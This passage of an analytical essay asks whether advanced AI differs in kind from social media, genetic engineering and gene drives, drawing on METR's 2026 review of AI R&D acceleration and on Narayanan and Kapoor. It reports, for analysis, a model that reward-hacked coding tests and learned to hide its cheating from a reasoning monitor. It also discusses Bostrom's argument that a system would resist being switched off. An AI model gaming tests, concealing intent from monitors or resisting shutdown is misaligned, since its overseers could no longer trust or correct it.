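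US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included this, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). Without a text, the two sides can mean different things by "involved". For example, an officer who approves a computer's list of a hundred targets in one minute is involved in the decision but has little control over it.

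Even a written promise of this kind would be hard to check. Inspectors can't tell by looking at a drone whether its software waits for a person's approval, and an army could change the software after they left. A limit on training large models would be easier to verify, because inspectors can count chips and visit data centres. But the United States already restricts chip exports to hold China back, which gives China a strong reason to make its own. If it succeeds, the American restrictions will lose much of their force, and any limit on Chinese training will depend on whether China is willing to let inspectors in.

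## Whether advanced AI differs in kind

Getting inspectors into a rival's data centres is a familiar kind of problem, since arms control has always faced it. Many people who worry about advanced AI think it also poses problems that no earlier technology did. They argue that it differs in kind from social media and genetic modification, which makes both of them weak precedents. Their case has four premises:

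1. AI will be able to do most mental work, including inventing other technologies.
2. It can pursue goals and respond to attempts to stop it.
3. It speeds up its own development.
4. Its worst outcome could be irreversible.

They conclude that a good record with earlier technologies does not limit how much risk AI could pose, and that rules built for social media or genetically modified crops would not be enough to control it.

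Someone can accept both conclusions without expecting a catastrophe. Suppose they give each of the four premises an independent 80% chance of being true. The chance that all four are true is then 41% (0.8⁴), but the chance that at least one is true is 99.8%. A forecast of disaster usually needs several of the premises to be true, whereas a single relevant difference can undermine a comparison. Not every difference is relevant. For example, an AI system's ability to prove theorems has no bearing on whether the company that made it hides what it knows about teenage users.

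### A century of predictions

The idea that technology is heading for a break with the past is older than computers. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces it to the American historian Henry Adams. In 1904 Adams noticed that coal extraction kept doubling and extended the pattern to technology in general and eventually to thought. He predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

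Later versions of the argument rest on more than an extrapolated curve. In 1993 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge argued that steady acceleration, machines that design better machines, and competition to get there first would carry technology past the human level. Vinge thought this outcome was inevitable, as does the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects it in the mid-2040s. Kurzweil accepts that any one technology levels off, but he thinks a new one then takes over and progress as a whole keeps accelerating. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), calls the outcome likely if current trends continue and if machines can become far more intelligent than people.

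Fisher and Severini think that claims of inevitability need strong arguments, and Adams's date is a good example of such a claim. Bostrom's version is easier to defend, and it is strong enough for the argument about precedents. A regulator who saw even a one-in-ten chance that AI would be unlike anything before it would have reason not to rely on the record of GM maize.

### Mental work and invention

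The online essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) states the first premise as broadly as possible, arguing that every earlier technology complemented human thought, whereas AI emulates it. This overstates the contrast, because electronic computers replaced people who did sums for a living. The range of work that one system can do is new. The essay cites an OpenAI model that disproved a central conjecture in geometry, and AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins with about 90% accuracy. Earlier computer methods had been stuck at about 40%, a score the essay wrongly attributes to people.

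Social media complicates this premise because it also spread into every part of life, from friendship to elections. But it did much the same thing everywhere. It passed material between people and chose what each of them saw, and a system that ranks feeds can't design a virus or find a flaw in a bank's software.

Recombinant DNA is harder to distinguish from advanced AI. The same techniques led to human insulin, weedkiller-tolerant soya and Soviet weapons, and nobody at Asilomar could have listed all their uses. But people had to invent each of those products, at the speed of laboratory work. If AI systems do more of the inventing, new hazards could appear faster, and in fields whose regulators have never dealt with AI. The safety record of a modified crop or a social media feed contains no information about technologies that nobody has invented yet.

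### Goals and countermeasures

Bostrom argues that a capable system with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, because both would help it reach the goal. Stuart Russell makes the same point with the example of a robot that can't fetch coffee if it is switched off. Genetically modified soya and the algorithms that rank social media feeds don't pose this problem for regulators.

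An OpenAI experiment provides some evidence that AI systems can adapt to countermeasures. *Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior* (2025), by Bowen Baker and colleagues, describes a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks during training, for example by making tests pass without solving the problem. A second model caught much of the cheating by reading the first model's written reasoning. The researchers then penalised reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. After enough of this training, the model still cheated but often no longer wrote about it.

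Living things also adapt to countermeasures, but evolution cannot anticipate them. A weed population becomes resistant only after a weedkiller has killed many of the plants that lack a resistance gene. Software that can read a description of a safeguard, by contrast, might find a way around it before anyone has used the safeguard.

Social media companies also had goals and took countermeasures. Facebook, for example, suspended the accounts of outsiders who studied its advertising. Experience with regulating Meta as a company may therefore be a better guide to goal-directed AI than experience with regulating its feed. The comparison is still limited, because a fine deters a company by costing its shareholders money, and nobody knows what would deter an AI system.

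There is some evidence for this premise, but it is narrow. Baker's experiment shows that training can produce evasion on programming tasks, but not that an AI can carry out a plan against people who are trying to stop it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that autonomous AI agents were also involved in several high-profile hacking incidents in 2026. But those agents may have been following a person's instructions.

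### AI that speeds up AI research

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Genetic engineering had a weaker version of this feedback. Better tools for reading DNA helped biologists develop better tools for changing it, but the biologists still had to wait for cells to grow.

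The best evidence on AI comes from METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes their main conclusions in his commentary *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.

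| Measure | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's index of test scores, since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Different ways of analysing the test scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Test scores with other companies' models included | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's own earlier estimate, without its newest unreleased models | 1.7 times |
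| Staff members' informal estimates of their own productivity | About 12 times |

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. On a simple reading, Anthropic would have reached only about 1.2 times its old pace without that assistance.

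The staff estimates are the least informative figure in the table. METR considered them very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), partly because one person's gain is not the same as the whole company's. If researchers spend half their time coding and half choosing ideas and interpreting results, and neither kind of work can replace the other, even instant coding would only double their output. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, has examined this kind of bottleneck, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

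METR's main estimate also has limits. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement in ordinary work. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period, which would make the later pace look faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. He said that publishing the details could show others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

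AI could speed up research without causing an explosion in ability, because whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how quickly the remaining problems get harder. Suppose, using invented numbers, that doubling a model's ability takes 12 months and that each doubling makes research 1.5 times as fast. If each further doubling takes 1.2 times as much work as the one before, the next will take 9.6 months (12 × 1.2 ÷ 1.5) and the one after that 7.7. All the doublings together, including the first, would take no more than 60 months, so on paper ability would grow without limit within five years. If each doubling instead takes 1.8 times as much work, the next two will take 14.4 and 17.3 months, and progress will slow down even though AI is speeding up the research.

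METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but was not confident, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the review. It was also told that AI was mainly assisting researchers rather than working alone. The premise that AI speeds up its own development is therefore well supported, at least at one company, but nobody has yet shown that the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself.

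### Gene drives and irreversible harm

Some products of genetic engineering, such as gene drives, could be harder to recall than any AI system now in use. A gene drive is an engineered gene that spreads through a wild population. An animal with one copy of an ordinary gene passes it to about half its offspring, but a gene drive cuts the matching chromosome and copies itself into the gap, so nearly all the offspring inherit it.

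In the ideal case, where a gene drive always copies itself and does the animal no harm, the share of chromosomes without it is squared in every generation. If a release puts the drive on 1% of the chromosomes, the share without it falls from 0.99 to 0.98, then 0.96, then 0.92. The drive is on about 72% of the chromosomes after seven generations and more than 99% after nine, which for mosquitoes could take less than a year. In 2018 researchers at Imperial College London reported that a drive had spread through caged malaria mosquitoes within 7 to 11 generations and wiped them out, because females with two copies could not reproduce.

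Gene drives show that a technology can spread on its own, perhaps irreversibly, without any intelligence. AI systems ordinarily spread only when people copy them, and they need chips, electricity and usually someone to pay for both.

A gene drive has limits that a capable AI might not have. It stays mostly within one species, spreads only through sexual reproduction and moves at the speed of that species' generations. In humans, nine generations would take more than two centuries. Scientists could also try to stop one drive by releasing another, and the first would not adapt to counter it. The fear that an AI disaster would be permanent therefore depends on the earlier premises that a system could gain control of important resources and resist the people trying to take them back. Without those abilities, most AI failures could be reversed with some effort and expense.

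### Manheim on biological risk

Among dangerous organisms, germs are the most direct comparison for AI. David Manheim (2024), in *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*, argues that the differences between the two matter more than the similarities. His first reason is that germs attack bodies, which have evolved defences and which scientists understand better every year. Besides bodies, AI could also do harm through computer networks, financial systems, courts, politics and infrastructure, few of which evolved or were designed to withstand such an attack.

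Manheim also compares the defences. Public health has laboratories, reporting systems, safety standards and a treaty against biological weapons. In 2024, at most a few thousand people worked on AI's risks, with perhaps tens of millions of dollars a year. Researchers who handle germs have a personal reason to follow the rules, because they could be the first to fall ill, while many AI researchers opposed any rules.

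Manheim writes that global health receives tens of trillions of dollars a year, but the world spends about $10 trillion a year on all health care. The weapons treaty also looks less effective given the Soviet programme. Manheim wrote that no body existed to receive reports of serious AI incidents, but California now requires AI developers to report them to the state. That change supports a narrower version of his argument, in which governments can build some of the institutions for AI that public health already has, but can do much less about the number of ways AI could cause harm.

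One reader objected that it makes no sense to add up similarities and subtract differences, since each difference matters only to certain claims. Manheim replied that people do make the general claim, and that he accepts specific ones. He accepts the argument that COVID-19 showed the value of acting early against exponential growth, but rejects the argument that AI needs regulation like that for germs simply because both are dangerous. They disagree less than they seem to, since both would judge an analogy by the specific claim it is meant to support. That rule would also exclude many loose comparisons with social media and GM crops.

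### The case that AI is normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that AI is exceptional. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare it to electricity and the internet, which changed societies profoundly but over decades. They expect change to be slow even if AI research keeps advancing, because it takes time to turn a new method into a product, persuade people to use it and reorganise work around it.

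Electricity is their main historical example. Nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, productivity gains were still hard to find, because factory owners had to redesign whole buildings around production lines. Adoption of generative AI also looked slower in 2024 than headlines suggested. About 40% of American adults used it that August, but its use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

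Safety concerns slow adoption further. The American company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is little help to a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the problem. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because companies could not let the cars crash in order to learn.

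Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control for similar reasons. An organisation will not normally give a system important decisions until it has proved reliable in lesser ones, so a machine that took instructions absurdly literally would fail early. Engineers can also limit what a system can access, monitor it, and build in switches that stop it when something goes wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that "superintelligence" means much, because the fair comparison is between AI and people with AI tools. They treat deception by AI systems as an important engineering problem and regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative.

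Narayanan and Kapoor use social media as their example of a technology that went badly. When a self-driving car hits someone, everyone can see which product failed, and the company suffers for it. Researchers cannot easily tell whether a social media feed is to blame for a teenager's depression, so neither the market nor the law corrected social media companies in time. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble self-driving cars and others to resemble feeds, which is a good reason to collect evidence early.

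They mainly advise resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage when something goes wrong. They oppose most attempts to restrict powerful AI to a few organisations, partly because a flaw in a widely shared system would then affect everyone who relied on it. They admit that some of their proposals, such as encouraging open models, could make a superintelligent system harder to control if their predictions are wrong. They also leave out military AI, although much of the rivalry between the United States and China concerns it. A reviewer in the legal journal Jotwell interprets their argument as a case against early laws aimed at AI catastrophe, but not against laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

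### Slow spread and continued control

Slow adoption would not by itself make AI normal, because a change can take decades and still be unlike anything before it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that institutions change slowly but attributes this to the institutions rather than to AI. The essay also disputes the comparison with personal computers, arguing that AI is more like social media or smartphones, which spread within years.

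The essay uses chess as an example of misplaced confidence in people. After Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, Kasparov promoted teams of people and computers, which for some years could beat the best computers playing alone. By about 2013 the human partner no longer helped. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this about chess, where speed matters greatly, but they predicted that AI would not clearly outperform trained people at forecasting world events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The essay argues that these predictions have already failed or soon will. Comparing AI with people who use AI tools can also hide a loss of control, because a person who approves every suggestion without understanding it still counts as part of the team.

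In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor warned against confusing access with use. Nearly a year after OpenAI introduced models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on a given day. They also dismissed a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users faster than Facebook or Instagram, because social networks start slowly when few people have joined, while a chatbot is useful from the first user.

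Events in 2026 have supported some parts of their argument more than others. METR's finding that people still direct most of Anthropic's research fits their expectation that AI will mainly assist workers. METR's reliance on easily checked tasks also fits their warning that tests overstate how useful AI is in practice. Faster invention at one company does not show that hospitals or courts are adopting AI any faster.

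The evidence on revenue and software points the other way. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies grew by a factor of 3.2 in 2024 and 4.7 in 2025. Early in 2026 it was growing at a rate of 8 times a year. Revenue is an imperfect measure of adoption, since a few heavy users can account for much of it, but it does reflect paid use. In 2025, AI's effect on real software engineering appeared modest to Narayanan and Kapoor. A year later, according to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, Anthropic's programming tool had written about 90% of its own code. Software may be a special case, because programmers can test the results quickly and need nobody's permission to use them.

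METR's assessment is hardest to reconcile with the claim that the risks of AI arise when companies deploy it, not when they develop it. According to The Indian Express, the models behind Anthropic's recent gains included several it had not released. A developer can therefore be the first large user of its own system, long before a hospital tests it or a regulator sees it. The slowness of other institutions provides no protection during that period.

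In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI researchers were nowhere near recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors. They acknowledged in a footnote that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if researchers achieved it. METR did not find that Anthropic had achieved recursive self-improvement, but a doubling of pace, most of it probably due to AI, is hard to reconcile with the claim that researchers were nowhere near it.

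### Whether evidence could refute the premise

Some sceptics complain that no evidence can count against the claim that AI is different. When told that earlier fears proved exaggerated, defenders of the claim reply that superintelligence can't be grouped with earlier technologies. When told of an obstacle, such as slow laboratory work, they reply that enough intelligence would find a way round it. Because nobody has specified the future system, they can also assume it has whatever property their argument needs. The sceptics add that historians with full archives still disagree about what ended slavery, so predictions about an unprecedented machine deserve even less confidence.

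This criticism is fair when applied to the loosest form of the premise. Defenders of the premise can answer it by saying what they would expect to see if they were wrong.

| Premise | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| AI can do most mental work | AI stops improving at long, loosely defined work while its test scores keep rising |
| It pursues goals and reacts to countermeasures | More capable systems prove easier to monitor and correct in realistic trials |
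| It speeds up its own development | Later reviews like METR's find that the speed-up has shrunk or disappeared |
| Its worst outcome could be irreversible | Attempts to take control of important resources fail even when safeguards are weak |

METR's review was a test of this kind, since it could have found no acceleration. The last premise is much harder to test, because a hundred recoverable accidents would not rule out one that nobody could recover from. The sceptics' complaint is most justified about this premise, and those who hold it need to explain in detail how control would be lost.

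The difficulty of prediction also weakens the case for being confident that AI will be safe. History is a reasonable guide to how fast businesses adopt new tools, because their reasons for delay have not changed much. But electricity and television could never have replaced human thought in general, so their history is little help in judging whether machines can. Answering that question requires evidence about AI and some theory.

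### The argument from larger benefits

Other critics think the comparison with social media makes AI look worse than it is. Marc Andreessen, who invests in AI companies, argued in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that AI could give every child a patient tutor and every scientist a capable assistant. ITIF opposes hurried AI laws partly because it has similar hopes. On this view, a country would lose much more by restricting AI now than it would have lost by restricting Facebook in 2008.

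AI can also help defend against cyberattacks, a benefit with no close equivalent in social media. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that programmers can use AI to find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers do. A rule that made models useless for this work would leave defenders worse off, and a determined attacker could still train a separate model.

Rising revenue suggests that customers find AI valuable, but the amount people will pay for a product, or accept to give it up, can be a poor measure of how much it benefits them. In the Facebook experiments, people wanted payment to leave a site that was making them slightly less happy. This problem is more serious for a lonely teenager who pays for a companion chatbot than for a business that buys a coding assistant and can check whether its programmers finish more work.

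The critics are therefore right that social media's record does not justify restricting AI in general, though it remains relevant to AI products that compete for attention. Large benefits also weaken the case for waiting to see how AI develops, because people come to depend on a technology faster when it is more useful, and dependence made social media hard to change.

### Risk and governance as separate questions

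A precedent can be useful for governing a risk even when it is a weak guide to the risk itself. Nothing in Instagram's history indicates how likely AI research is to run out of control. But AI companies, like Facebook before them, have the evidence that outside researchers need and decide who sees it.

METR worked at Anthropic by invitation, and Anthropic could remove non-public information from METR's report. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* (2026), METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. A legal right of access would deal with this problem whether or not AI turns out to be a normal technology.

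Gene drives resemble the worst fears about AI more closely than Instagram does, because a gene drive, like the AI in those fears, could spread and be impossible to recall. Yet the tools for governing gene drives are hard to apply to AI. A laboratory can keep its mosquitoes behind several sets of doors and work in a country where escaped insects could not survive, but a developer can't isolate a model that it sells to millions of people over the internet.

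If AI does differ in kind, borrowed rules are not enough, though they can still help. Fines and lawsuits can still discipline a company that misleads parents, even though they would come too late for an irreversible disaster. Some rules may only need a faster schedule. Illinois will require yearly audits of large AI developers from 2028, and if METR's estimate is right and the pace holds, each audit will have to cover as much progress as used to take two years.
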